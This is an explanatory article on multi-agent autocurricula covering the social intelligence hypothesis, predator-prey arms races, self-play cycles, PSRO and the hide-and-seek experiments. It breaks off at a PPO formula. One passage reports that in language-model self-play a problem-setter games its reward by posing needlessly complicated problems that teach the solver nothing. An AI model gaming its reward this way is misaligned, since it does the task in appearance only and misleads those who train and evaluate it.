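# Multi-agent autocurricula: recreating social selection pressures in AI training

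## Social selection in animals and trial-and-error learning in machines

In machine learning, a curriculum is a series of tasks that a researcher arranges to make learning easier. An autocurriculum is a series of learning challenges that interacting agents create for one another as each adapts. An agent here is a program that observes a situation, acts in it and changes its behaviour according to the results. When two agents compete, an improvement in one makes the other's task harder, so the other has to improve too. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduced the term in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019).

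In biology, a selection pressure is a feature of the environment that causes organisms with certain inherited traits to leave more descendants than others. A cold climate, for example, favors thick fur. For an animal that lives in a group, the environment includes the other members. According to the social intelligence hypothesis, the demands of living with others selected for greater cognitive ability in animals. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, argue that AI research should draw on similar social processes, because interacting agents keep changing the data that the others learn from. They also concede that multi-agent methods had not yet produced innovation that keeps building on itself. Machine training has selection pressures only by analogy, since programs in training do not usually have descendants.

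The comparison raises two questions. The first is whether interaction among agents produces open-ended capability, meaning that the agents keep developing new and more capable behaviour without settling into a fixed pattern or repeating earlier ones. The second is whether it produces anything like an animal mind, either in the agents' abilities or in their dispositions. Dispositions are stable tendencies, such as aggression or reciprocity, that show across many situations and goals. The answers could differ, since a program might keep improving at chess without acquiring anything like rivalry.

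### The social intelligence hypothesis

Before the 1980s, most researchers assumed that intelligence had evolved to deal with physical problems such as finding food and noticing danger, as Byrne recalls in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* (2018). They treated complex societies as a by-product of intelligence. Alison Jolly studied lemurs, which were highly social but seemed inept with objects. In 1966 she suggested that the complexity of social life might instead have produced general intelligence.

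Humphrey (1976) reached a similar view in *The social function of intellect* after studying apes. Apes reason inventively in laboratory tests, yet he knew of no case in the field where a chimpanzee had used its full powers of inference on a practical problem. Chimpanzees probe termite mounds with sticks, but they learn the technique by trial and error or by copying. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains had plentiful food, few predators and little to do. Since life in the forest did not seem to require such intelligence, Humphrey proposed that "the chief role of creative intellect is to hold society together". He used Robinson Crusoe as an example, suggesting that Crusoe's real difficulties began when Man Friday arrived and he had to deal with another person.

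Companions are harder to deal with than sticks because they react. A social animal has to work out the consequences of its own behaviour and the likely behaviour of others, using evidence that changes partly because of its own actions. Humphrey compared this with chess, where a player must look ahead through a branching tree of moves and replies. He said the comparison fails in one respect, because a good chess player plays only to win, while social animals are made less selfish by sympathy and each tends to make its partner's goals partly its own.

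From this he derived a self-reinforcing process. If cleverness is heritable, cleverer animals do better socially, and social success brings more offspring, then cleverness spreads. Because an animal's rivals belong to its own breeding community, each generation faces cleverer rivals than the last, and a level of skill that once gave an advantage becomes ordinary. Humphrey called this an evolutionary "ratchet", "acting like a self-winding watch". He thought the process would eventually reach a limit, when social arguments took more time to settle than animals could spare.

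In a 1988 book, Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten gave the idea its best-known label, Machiavellian intelligence. The name suggests deceit, which is part of the hypothesis. For example, a young monkey that wants an adult's food may scream, bring its high-ranking mother running, and eat what the displaced adult leaves behind. But Byrne stresses that the hypothesis applies equally to friendship, reconciliation and mutual aid. As he defines it, success comes from balancing cooperation and competition with many different individuals. Whiten and Byrne (1997), in *Machiavellian intelligence*, admitted that their 1988 book had contained no single clear definition and described the label as "a banner for a cluster of hypotheses". Comparisons between species have since given conflicting results, and Byrne now rules the hypothesis out as a complete explanation.

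*The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) modelled this ratchet mathematically, simulating groups of 50 to 150 individuals in which males compete for mates by using learned strategies. Genes set how easily a brain learns a strategy and how many strategies it can hold, and both traits reduce survival. Neither trait is useful without the other, so the simulated populations stayed near zero on both for thousands of generations, until the two happened to occur together for long enough to give an advantage. Abilities then rose steeply and levelled off when the survival disadvantages of large brains offset the benefits. During the rise, the strategies became simpler on average, because simple ones are easier to learn and spread faster. Gavrilets and Vose presented the model as a check on whether this explanation is plausible, and did not claim that it shows what happened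 in human evolution.

### Arms races

Humphrey's ratchet is one case of a more general process. *Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) describes how an adaptation in one lineage, such as a predator, may change the selection pressure on another, such as its prey, and lead to a counter-adaptation. If each side keeps adapting to the other, runaway escalation may result. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013) gives "swords get sharper, so shields get thicker, so swords get sharper still" as the popular summary.

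Garter snakes and newts in western North America are a well-measured example of coevolution. The newts carry tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks nerve signals, and some hold enough to kill ten to twenty people. Some of the snakes have evolved altered nerve and muscle channels that resist the poison, but these snakes move more slowly. Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008), in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, compared the two species at 28 sites from British Columbia to southern California. Where newts were more poisonous, snakes were generally more resistant (a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean identical ordering).

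The race had also stopped in places. At ten localities the snakes could eat the local newts without any ill effect. In six of these the newts had little or no poison, so there may never have been much of a race. In the other four the newts were moderately to highly toxic, but the snakes' resistance had outpaced their toxicity. Neither a slightly more poisonous newt nor a slightly more resistant snake gains anything there, since the snakes can already eat the newts safely. Hague, Stokes and colleagues (2020) caution in *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution* that a match between toxicity and resistance across localities can also arise from the way populations are structured, without any reciprocal selection.

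Hanifin and his co-authors never found the newts ahead, although a well-known rule of thumb, the "life-dinner principle", holds that prey should lead because they risk their lives while predators risk only a meal. But a snake that swallows a deadly newt risks its life too. In *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024) derived models in which outcomes do not always follow the principle.

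Dawkins and Krebs listed several ways for an arms race to end. One lineage may drive the other extinct, or reach an optimum that the other cannot disturb. Both may settle into an arrangement that suits each well enough, as flowers and bees have. Or the race may cycle indefinitely. Cycling can still produce useful changes, and *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* reports coevolution that led to increasingly intelligent behaviour without escalating.

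### Learning from reward

The agents in this field mostly learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. For example, a simulated robot might start at the foot of a T-shaped corridor. At the top it can turn left into an empty room or right into a room with food, but it cannot see into either room beforehand. The robot's position is its observation, and its possible moves are its actions. It earns a reward of 1 for entering the room with food and 0 for entering the empty one. Each run from the foot of the corridor to a room is an episode, after which the robot returns to the start. The robot's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and it is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights.

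The weights begin at random values, and we can suppose that the robot turns right half the time at first. After each episode, the training algorithm shifts the weights to make actions that led to reward more probable. If *p* is the probability of a right turn, the average reward per episode is also *p*. If a single weight *w* controls the turn through the usual formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)), the average reward rises with *w* at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), and this slope determines the average size of the correction. The slope is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.01 at *p* = 0.99, and it approaches 0 as *p* approaches 1. Once the robot has solved its task, further episodes therefore barely change the weights.

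Leibo and colleagues make the same point with a single-player version of the board game Go. The player places black stones on the grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn.

Learning is just as slow when success is rare, as it is for a robot that turns right, towards the food, only once in a hundred episodes. It is much slower when success requires a long chain of correct moves. An agent that makes fifty two-way choices at random will get them all right about once in a quadrillion attempts. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues say this is why simple trial and error fails in large worlds, because the agent may wait so long for its first success that learning never starts. A task can therefore be too easy or too hard for an agent to learn anything from it, and a fixed task that starts at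 a useful difficulty stops being useful as the agent improves.

A high score also doesn't show whether the robot has learned to search for food or only to turn right. A transfer test checks whether what the robot learned carries over to a task outside training. In the corridor, an experimenter could move the food to the left-hand room and add a window so that the robot can see it. A robot that had learned only to turn right would go past the room without entering.

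### Opponents and self-play

If a second agent chooses where to hide the food and loses 1 whenever the robot gains 1, the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. If the hider picks the right-hand room with probability *q*, the slope for the robot becomes *p*(1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1). While the hider favours the right, training still pushes the robot right, only at a different pace. Once the hider favours the left, the slope turns negative. The robot's score drops even though its policy hasn't changed, and training starts to push it left. Turning left is now its best response, the strategy that does best against what the other side is doing. This new task arose from the hider's change in behaviour, without a programmer writing it. With only two rooms, though, the agents have little to discover beyond left and right, so the case for autocurricula depends on richer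 games offering more.

Self-play means training a policy against current or past copies of itself. Its advantage is that the difficulty adjusts to the policy's skill. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues observe that a beginner who trains only against a grandmaster never wins, and so never receives a reward to learn from. Against another beginner, it wins fairly often, and its opponent improves as it does. Leibo and colleagues cite as an early success TD-Gammon, a 1990s program that was the first to compete with human experts at backgammon.

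### Evolution, lifetime learning and training

Leibo and colleagues deliberately use one term, "adaptive unit", for an evolving species, a reinforcement learning agent and a society whose culture changes, because many of the same principles apply to both evolution and learning. This is reasonable in a theory of how challenges arise, but a comparison between trained agents and animals needs to distinguish the two processes.

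| Process | What changes | What decides which changes last | Timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | How common each gene is in a population | Which individuals leave more descendants | Generations |
| Lifetime learning | One animal's nervous system | Its experience, together with inherited drives and capacities | Moments to years |
| Training | The weights of a network | A reward that the designers specify | As many episodes as the computers run |

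Even in animals, it is easy to mistake the effects of individual development for those of natural selection. *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* (Ashton, Thornton and Ridley, 2018) describes tests on wild Australian magpies living in groups of three to twelve. Birds from larger groups did better on four tests of learning, memory and self-control. When the researchers tested young birds 100, 200 and 300 days after they left the nest, the link with group size emerged only as the birds grew older. This suggests that living in a larger group affects how a bird develops, which requires no genetic change. Natural selection might still play a part, since females that performed better also reproduced more successfully, but only if their offspring inherit the ability.

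Training partly resembles both lifetime learning and evolution. As in lifetime learning, one network changes through its own experience. But a network that starts from random weights has no inherited instincts, so training has to supply what evolution would have given an animal at birth. Some methods also borrow from population biology. Leibo and colleagues describe Malthusian reinforcement learning, in which groups of agents grow when they succeed, and this growth intensifies competition for limited resources.

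Reward also differs from animal drives such as hunger. Animals feel hunger because ancestors that sought food left more descendants, and hunger directs their behavior throughout their lives. The robot's reward is a number that its designers assigned to a room and that the algorithm used to adjust the weights. After training, the robot can keep turning right without any reward. We can't infer from the reward whether the robot wants food, or wants anything.

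## How competing agents set one another's tasks, and when the sequence stops

Once a robot has learned to get through a corridor, it can learn nothing more until someone builds it a new task. Leibo and colleagues call this the "problem problem". They define intelligence as the ability to adapt to many complex environments, so an agent can become only as clever as its environments require, however well it learns. Making agents more intelligent therefore takes a growing supply of harder and more varied environments. Researchers had been building these by hand, including virtual mazes, foraging grounds and memory tests from psychology, and the work was much like designing video games.

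Their solution is to let other learners supply the tasks. Giving the lone Go player an opponent turns the exercise into a game that has occupied people for millennia. Leibo and colleagues suggest that evolution avoids the problem in the same way, because each species' innovations change the conditions in which other species live. Early photosynthesizers, for instance, released most of the oxygen that many later organisms depended on.

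### Strategy, implementation and exploration

A competing agent has to learn both strategic choices and implementation policies. A strategic choice is a decision whose value depends on what others do, such as whether to attack or defend. An implementation policy is the sequence of elementary actions that carries out the choice. Implementation is trivial in rock-paper-scissors, where a player only has to make a hand shape. But an agent that steers a simulated body by small movements may need a great many episodes to learn how to defend anything.

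When the hider in the corridor game began to favour the left-hand room, turning left became the robot's best response. Leibo and colleagues call such a change a challenge, meaning a shift in the value of one policy relative to others. If the new strategy is hard to carry out, the agent also has to learn how, and once it has, the rival's best response may change. A challenge can also be an opportunity, as when animals reach an uninhabited island and may be able to feed in ways that competitors had made useless on the mainland.

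Reinforcement learning textbooks usually describe a trade-off between exploitation, which is repeating the best action found so far, and exploration, which is trying other actions at the risk of a lower reward. When an agent's rivals are also learning, it ends up in new situations even if it always does what currently seems best, because the rivals keep changing. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". It can free an agent from a local optimum, a policy that any small change makes worse although a very different policy would do better. Once a rival finds a way to beat the old policy, small changes start to improve the agent's results again and learning resumes. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues add that rivals also give exploration a direction. If a designer rewards curiosity instead, the designer still has to decide what the agent should be curious about.

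*Automatic Curricula in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graepel, 2020) gives board games, a capture-the-flag video game and cooperation problems as examples of the process. However, the mechanism guarantees only that the task will change. The new task might be harder than the last one, or it might be one the agent solved long ago.

### Challenges from rivals and from within a group

An exogenous challenge comes from outside the individual or group that has to adapt. A chess player faces one when an opponent adopts a new opening, as does a prey species when its predators become faster. Dawkins and Krebs called a series of such challenges an arms race, a term applied here to learners as well as species.

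An endogenous challenge comes from conflict or poor coordination among the members of a group, or among the parts of an organism. In cancer, for example, cells that normally serve the body multiply at its expense. Worker insects sometimes harm their colony in a similar way by laying their own eggs. Among people and artificial agents, the typical case is a social dilemma, in which each individual gains by acting selfishly but everyone is worse off if all of them do so.

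Leibo and colleagues argue that solving one social dilemma tends to create another. A fishing village might hire guards to stop people from emptying a shared lake. Everyone benefits from the guards, but each villager would rather the others paid them, and someone has to make sure the guards don't take bribes. Rules for supervising the guards then need enforcement too. The result could be a sequence of problems of growing scope, an autocurriculum for the village as a whole. Leibo and colleagues list as an open question whether this "no-free-lunch" property can be stated formally, so it remains a conjecture.

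The two kinds of challenge also interact. Insect colonies that suppress conflict among their workers tend to beat colonies that don't, so competition between groups can favour cooperation within them. The mathematical results mostly concern the simplest exogenous case, a zero-sum game between two players.

### Why self-play improves in a game of skill

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe such a game by a payoff function *f*(*v*, *w*), which gives the result for policy *v* when it plays policy *w*. A positive number is a win for *v*, a negative number is a loss and zero is a tie. Because the game is zero-sum, the function is antisymmetric:

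*f*(*v*, *w*) = −*f*(*w*, *v*)

For example, *f*(*v*, *w*) can be the probability that *v* beats *w*, minus one half. If *v* beats *w* in 70% of games, then *f*(*v*, *w*) = 0.2 and *f*(*w*, *v*) = −0.2. A policy that plays itself always scores 0.

Self-play starts with a policy *v*₁, trains a policy *v*₂ that beats it, trains *v*₃ to beat *v*₂, and so on. Ideally each new policy would be the best response to the one before, but training rarely finds it, and Balduzzi and colleagues require only that each new policy beat its predecessor by more than a small amount ε.

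In a game of pure skill, each policy has a rating *s*, and the payoff is the difference between the two ratings:

*f*(*v*, *w*) = *s*(*v*) − *s*(*w*)

If *v*₂ beats *v*₁ by more than ε, then its rating *s*(*v*₂) exceeds *s*(*v*₁) by more than ε. The same holds at every later step, so after ten steps the rating has risen by more than 10ε. The newest policy also beats all the earlier ones, including those it never met in training, because its rating is higher than theirs. Balduzzi and colleagues call such a game transitive.

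In a perfectly transitive game, though, self-play has no advantage over practice against one fixed opponent. The opponent's rating only subtracts a constant from the learner's score, so the same changes to the learner help against everyone. The advantage appears when the payoff is a chance of winning, which can't rise above 100%. In the Elo system that chess players use, the probability that *v* beats *w* is 1/(1 + e^(−α(*s*(*v*) − *s*(*w*)))), where α is a positive constant. With α = 1, a learner that is five rating points ahead wins 99.3% of its games, and a small increase in skill raises that figure less than a thirtieth as much as it would against an equal. The same flattening stopped the robot from learning in its corridor, and self-play avoids it by keeping the two ratings close.

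Even here, the sequence must end if *s* has a highest possible value, because the number of steps can't exceed the range of *s* divided by ε. Training may also stop well before *s* reaches that value. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that progress in a transitive game can stall because training has reached a local optimum or because the network can't represent a better policy.

### Why self-play goes round in rock-paper-scissors

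The payoffs in rock-paper-scissors are also antisymmetric:

| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose self-play starts with rock. The best response to rock is paper, the best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock. After three steps, training is back at rock, although each new policy beat the one before by the largest possible margin. No rating *s* could describe this game, because paper would need a higher rating than rock, scissors a higher one than paper, and rock a higher one than scissors.

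*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains the difference in general terms. A single learner has one objective, and its value shows whether training is making progress. When several agents learn at once, there is usually no single quantity that they are all improving, so progress is hard to measure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) still lists this as an open problem. If two equally matched agents each win half their games, they may both be improving quickly, or they may be cycling through the same strategies.

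Balduzzi and colleagues call a game cyclic if every policy's payoffs average to zero across all opponents, so that wins against some are balanced by losses to others. Self-play can repeat itself in such a game even when there are infinitely many policies. In their "disc game", each policy is a point in a disc, and the payoff is *f*(*v*, *w*) = *v*₁*w*₂ − *v*₂*w*₁, where the subscripts mark a point's two coordinates. The best response to any point other than the centre is on the rim, a quarter-turn away, so self-play returns to its first best response after four more steps.

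A neural network can fall into a similar cycle by forgetting. Training against the current opponent changes the weights that worked against earlier ones, so the newest policy may lose to an old one that its predecessors had learned to beat. The old strategy then becomes worth using again. Leibo and colleagues point out that the details may look different each time even though the underlying challenge is the same.

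An agent may also discard a strategy because it has learned a better one. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by self-play, rediscovered several standard corner sequences that human experts use and later dropped some of them for new variations. The related program AlphaZero also changed its preferred chess openings during training. Leibo and colleagues presume that the older moves had proved inferior. Researchers need to test the new policy against the old ones to tell such an improvement from forgetting.

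### Splitting a game into skill and cycles

Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of this kind is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. When there are only a few strategies, we can find the two parts by rating each strategy by its average payoff. The differences between ratings give the transitive part, and subtracting them from the payoffs leaves the cyclic part.

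Suppose there are three ways of playing, *a*, *b* and *c*, and that *b* beats *a* by 1 point, *c* beats *b* by 1 point, and *c* beats *a* by only 0.5. Counting the zero that each scores against itself, the average payoffs are −0.5 for *a*, 0 for *b* and 0.5 for *c*. Using these averages as ratings, we would expect *b* to beat *a* by 0.5, *c* to beat *b* by 0.5 and *c* to beat *a* by 1. Subtracting these predictions from the actual results leaves a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which *b* beats *a*, *c* beats *b* and *a* beats *c*, each by 0.5.

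Self-play still works in this example, moving from *a* to *b* to *c* and stopping there because nothing beats *c*. But if *a* beat *c* by half a point instead, the ratings would be about −0.17, 0 and 0.17, and the cyclic part would grow to about 0.83. Self-play would then go from *c* back to *a*, even though *c* has the best average result. A game can therefore reward skill to some extent and still make self-play cycle.

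### The spinning top

The size of the cyclic part depends on the game. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the games people enjoy share a typical shape. Its height represents skill, and its width represents the number of styles that beat one another in cycles at that skill level. The shape is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything. It is widest somewhere in the middle, where players have many styles with different strengths and weaknesses. It narrows again towards the top because the strongest players have fewer viable alternatives and the result depends more on skill than on style.

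They prove that the middle can be very wide. Two Go players could use their early stones as a code to tell each other which numbered strategy they are playing. Both then look up in a shared table which of them is supposed to win, and the other one resigns. Each player can send about 1,000 bits while either result is still possible, which is enough to number 2^1000 strategies. The table can assign the wins in any pattern, including one enormous cycle. This proves that long cycles exist in Go, but the strategies are weak ones that no human would play, and the proof doesn't show how often ordinary training runs into a cycle.

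Czarnecki and colleagues therefore also examined nine real games, including Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and the video game StarCraft II. For most of the games, they generated about 1,000 players with standard search programs, varying how far ahead each one looked and including some that tried to lose. They then found each game's Nash equilibrium, which in these games is a strategy or mixture of strategies that no opponent can beat on average. The strategies used in the equilibrium formed the top layer. They removed that layer and repeated the process with the remaining strategies until none were left. The layers were largest at middling skill and shrank towards both ends, as the hypothesis predicts.

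The evidence comes from a small sample of strategies, since tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10^567. The search programs may also have missed styles that a learning system would find. Some games clearly have a different shape. In Colonel Blotto, two players divide their coins among several areas at the same time, and whoever puts more coins on an area wins it. The number of strategies a Blotto player has to mix keeps growing with skill. Czarnecki and colleagues say such games are better suited to studying game theory than to playing for fun.

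A game's shape affects how many players training needs. In another experiment, researchers kept a fixed number of players and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the whole group on average. They always chose the weakest player that met this condition, to make the test hard. Small groups went round in cycles. Above a critical size, which differed from game to game, training reached the strongest strategy in almost every case. When a group covers all the styles at one skill level, a new player can beat every member only by being more skilled. No group was large enough in the disc game, while a single player was enough in a game that followed Elo ratings exactly.

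The narrowing near the top helps training because fewer styles remain to cover, but it also leaves strong players with fewer new problems to set one another. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues conclude that arms races alone produce limited innovation, because the agents' experience becomes less novel as they approach the top.

### Training against a stored population

The usual way to prevent cycles is to keep old policies and train against them as well as the newest one. Researchers in evolutionary computing were already doing this in the 1990s and 2000s. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the archives those researchers built to stop evolving populations from losing traits that might become useful again.

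In fictitious play, a method from the 1950s, each new strategy is a best response to the average of all earlier ones. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that the version for neural networks wastes many games on opponents that are now too weak to teach the learner anything. A later variant chooses each past opponent with a probability that depends on how often the learner beats it, so training can concentrate on the difficult ones.

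Rock-paper-scissors shows how slowly an average can change. Suppose the history contains one rock and one paper. Against an equal mixture, paper scores 0.5 on average, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the method adds another paper. Scissors becomes the best response only when the history has more than two papers for each rock. In two-player zero-sum games the average eventually approaches the equilibrium, but the latest policy may keep changing. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains, the neural version trains a separate network to imitate the agent's past play, and the convergence guarantee depends entirely on that network.

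Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a more general method called Policy Space Response Oracles. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a good response to a given opponent, such as reinforcement learning. The method has four steps:

1. Play the stored policies against one another and record the results in a payoff table.
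2. Use the table to choose a mixture of the stored policies, such as its Nash equilibrium.
3. Hold that mixture fixed and train a new policy to beat it.
4. Add the new policy to the store and begin again.

The opponents don't change during the third step, so the learner faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The table below shows the method applied to rock-paper-scissors, starting with rock alone and using the Nash equilibrium as the mixture.

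| Stored strategies | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock every time | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Paper every time | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third of each | None does better than a tie | 0 |

At first the method makes the same moves as self-play. When it has only rock and paper, paper always does at least as well as rock, so the equilibrium is to play paper every time. The method then adds scissors. Self-play would now train against scissors alone and go back to rock, but this method trains against an equal mixture of all three. Against that mixture, rock wins, loses and ties one third of the time each, for an average of 0, and so do paper and scissors. No strategy can average more than 0 against this mixture, so the method stops.

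The cycle and the learning both end because the store contains every strategy in the game, so the players can set one another no further problems. Lanctot and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors as an example of the worst case, in which the method has to collect every strategy before it finishes. They also cite evidence that many games need far fewer strategies. If a game has finitely many strategies and ends in a finite number of steps, the method reaches an equilibrium, provided that training can always find an improvement when one exists.

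It rarely gets that far in large games. Bighashdel and colleagues report that the number of rounds can grow exponentially in some games, and that researchers usually have only approximate best responses. When training fails to find an improvement, they can't be sure that none exists. The early mixtures can also be poor training opponents. If only rock and paper are stored, the equilibrium always plays paper, and in a larger game a policy trained against such a mixture may lose badly to the policies it leaves out. Lanctot and colleagues deal with this by giving every stored policy at least a small chance of being the opponent.

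Training against the equilibrium may stop too early. In the disc game, the policy at the centre ties with every other policy, and so does the average of any rock-paper-scissors trio spaced evenly around it. Because no policy beats that average, training stops as soon as it has such a trio, even if all three policies are close to the centre and win by only small margins. Stronger versions of the same three styles exist further out, and they would be better at exploiting an opponent who always plays rock.

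Balduzzi and colleagues train each useful policy only against opponents it already beats or ties with, which encourages each policy to strengthen its own style. Training each policy against the opponents it loses to would instead make rock more like scissors and paper more like rock, and the styles would all drift towards the centre.

They tested it on Colonel Blotto, with 10 coins and three areas, and on a related game with continuous choices. With the same number of training calls, it beat the alternatives, and ordinary self-play did worst. Much of self-play's disadvantage in Blotto came from discarding old policies. When the researchers kept them all, the resulting collection slightly outperformed those from training against the equilibrium or against a plain average. There are only 66 ways to divide 10 coins among three areas, so any method would eventually run out of new ones. The new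 method can also fill the store with narrow specialists that each exploit a single opponent.

### Memory and new material

Leibo and colleagues doubt that autocurricula will generate enough variety to solve the problem problem, because the agents may keep learning and unlearning the same things. They also see nothing uniquely human in the process. Other animals live with rivals and companions too, but only people have built up science and technology.

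Leibo and colleagues' proposed explanation is that humans have an exceptionally long cultural memory. People copy useful innovations from one another, which lets populations grow, and growth brings more competition and innovation. Larger populations are also less likely to lose a skill when one expert dies. In a second process, groups punish violent members, and over generations people become more tolerant. Tolerance improves communication, which makes rules easier to enforce. Leibo and colleagues leave open how to reproduce either process in software.

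A store of old policies preserves opponents, so new policies can't succeed by repeating old mistakes. Culture also preserves skills, which people combine into new ones. In rock-paper-scissors, a perfect memory of past policies ends the cycle, but there are no further skills to develop.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of memory in a much larger game, Core War, in which two or more short programs run in the same computer memory and try to make each other crash. A program can overwrite its opponents' code or its own, and in principle the game can express any computation. The researchers used a language model to write and modify the programs, and in each round they evolved a new one to defeat all the previous champions together.

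To test transfer, Kumar and colleagues ran the evolved programs against 294 programs written by humans. Programs evolved for a single round were specialists, and each defeated only about 28% of the human-written ones. Later rounds produced programs that did well against a wider range of opponents. Programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike, as if all were approaching one general-purpose strategy. The researchers compare this to the independent evolution of eyes in mammals and insects.

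The method itself may partly explain the convergence. Each new champion joins all the previous ones, so the hundredth changes the task less than the tenth did. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the objective changes less and less as the rounds go on. The history that prevents cycles therefore also reduces the pressure to find anything new. The experiment doesn't show whether the programs had come close to the best possible play or the search had just slowed down.

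Researchers disagree about how far such limits apply. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) takes the optimistic view that an autocurriculum could in theory grow without bound, limited only by the strategies the environment allows and what the agents can learn. Those are large exceptions, since the results on two-player games are mostly about running out of strategies. Still, a finite game can be so large that its end makes no practical difference. Leibo and colleagues observe that self-play does seem to keep finding new ideas in huge games such as chess and Go.

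Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think innovation can keep building on itself only when agents have more ways to interact than two-player zero-sum games allow. The spinning-top results give them a reason to expect stagnation in those games, but don't show that other games avoid it. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues themselves warn that groups with lasting relationships can get stuck in collective habits that no member can improve on alone.

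New strategies can also come from outside the competition. Ordinary self-play often settles on a local optimum and finds little variety, so *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) uses large pretrained models to write new strategies as code. This adds human knowledge that the competing agents didn't produce, but the supply of new strategies then depends partly on what the pretrained model already contains.

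Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, offer a theory of why such outside material might be necessary. They study a language model that sets itself problems, solves them and checks the answers. Their measure starts from the shortest description of the resulting data that a learner of limited size and computing time can manage. The description has two parts:

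total length = *S* + *H*

*S* is the length of the rules that the learner uses to predict the data, and *H* is the length of what it still can't predict. A long row of zeros has a low *S* and a low *H*, because it contains almost nothing to learn. Random coin tosses have a low *S* and a high *H*, because they contain plenty of data but no pattern. Useful practice material has a high *S*, and the same material can look random to a weak learner and orderly to a stronger one.

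A model can teach itself something in this way even without new facts, because some problems are much easier to set than to solve. Multiplying two large primes is easy, for example, but recovering them from the product is hard. However, a model of fixed size can absorb only so much structure. Liu and colleagues conclude that progress lasts only if the problem-setter keeps up with the solver, the model's capacity grows, and new information comes in from outside. Their experiments cover one coding task, so the claim that all self-play needs these things depends mainly on their theory.

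Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, reach a more hopeful result for mathematics. One program proposes theorems, and a second, cooperating program tries to prove them. Chen and Li represent theorems as points in a network, linked to their neighbours. The proposer starts from known theorems and moves along the links at random. If the network is well connected, and under certain assumptions about what a trained prover can do, the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially. The result also assumes a supply of theorems that the two programs don't have to create by outwitting each other.

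A large supply of new tasks doesn't ensure that they are worth solving. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that existing self-play methods for language models don't sustain learning over long periods, although in principle they could continue without limit. Most reward the problem-setter based only on how often the solver succeeds. The problem-setter learns to earn this reward with needlessly complicated problems that teach the solver nothing useful. Chen and Li propose favouring varied sets of theorems to counter the same tendency, which would require rewarding something other than difficulty.

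## Hide-and-seek: how agents came to use boxes and ramps

In rock-paper-scissors and Colonel Blotto, any strategy is easy to carry out. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI tried self-play in a simulated physical world, where agents also have to learn how to move things. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), they trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in an arena with boxes and ramps. The agents earned rewards only for hiding or finding. Over hundreds of millions of games, they learned to build shelters, to climb into them with ramps and to put the ramps out of use. In the earlier tool-use experiments the paper cites, researchers had given agents a direct incentive to use the tools.

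### The arena and the rules

A physics simulator calculated how everything in the arena moved and collided. The arena was a square 18 metres across, with walls and rooms in random places. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes and two ramps. At least three of the boxes were elongated.

The agents had round bodies and could turn and move across the floor in any direction. They could also grab the nearest object and drag it, or lock it in place. Both actions worked only on objects close in front of the agent. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

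The simulator gave each agent the positions, velocities and sizes of objects and other agents instead of camera images. It left out anything behind an obstacle or outside a 135-degree cone in front of the agent. Each agent also had 30 range sensors that measured the distance to its surroundings on all sides.

Each game lasted 240 steps. The first 96 (40%) were a preparation phase, in which the seekers couldn't move and nobody earned any reward. On each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider received +1 if the whole team was out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite, which made the game zero-sum between the teams. An agent that strayed too far outside the arena received −10.

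### Training

Hiders and seekers shared one set of network weights, and an input indicated which side each agent was on. Each agent acted on its own observations and kept its own memory of the game. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own weights, all six stages of strategy still appeared, but training took more games.

They used a standard algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It trains a second network, the value function, to estimate the total reward *V* that an agent can expect from its current situation, with later rewards counting slightly less. After each step, the algorithm compares the estimate with what happened:

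δ = *r* + 0.998 × *V*(next situation) − *V*(current situation)

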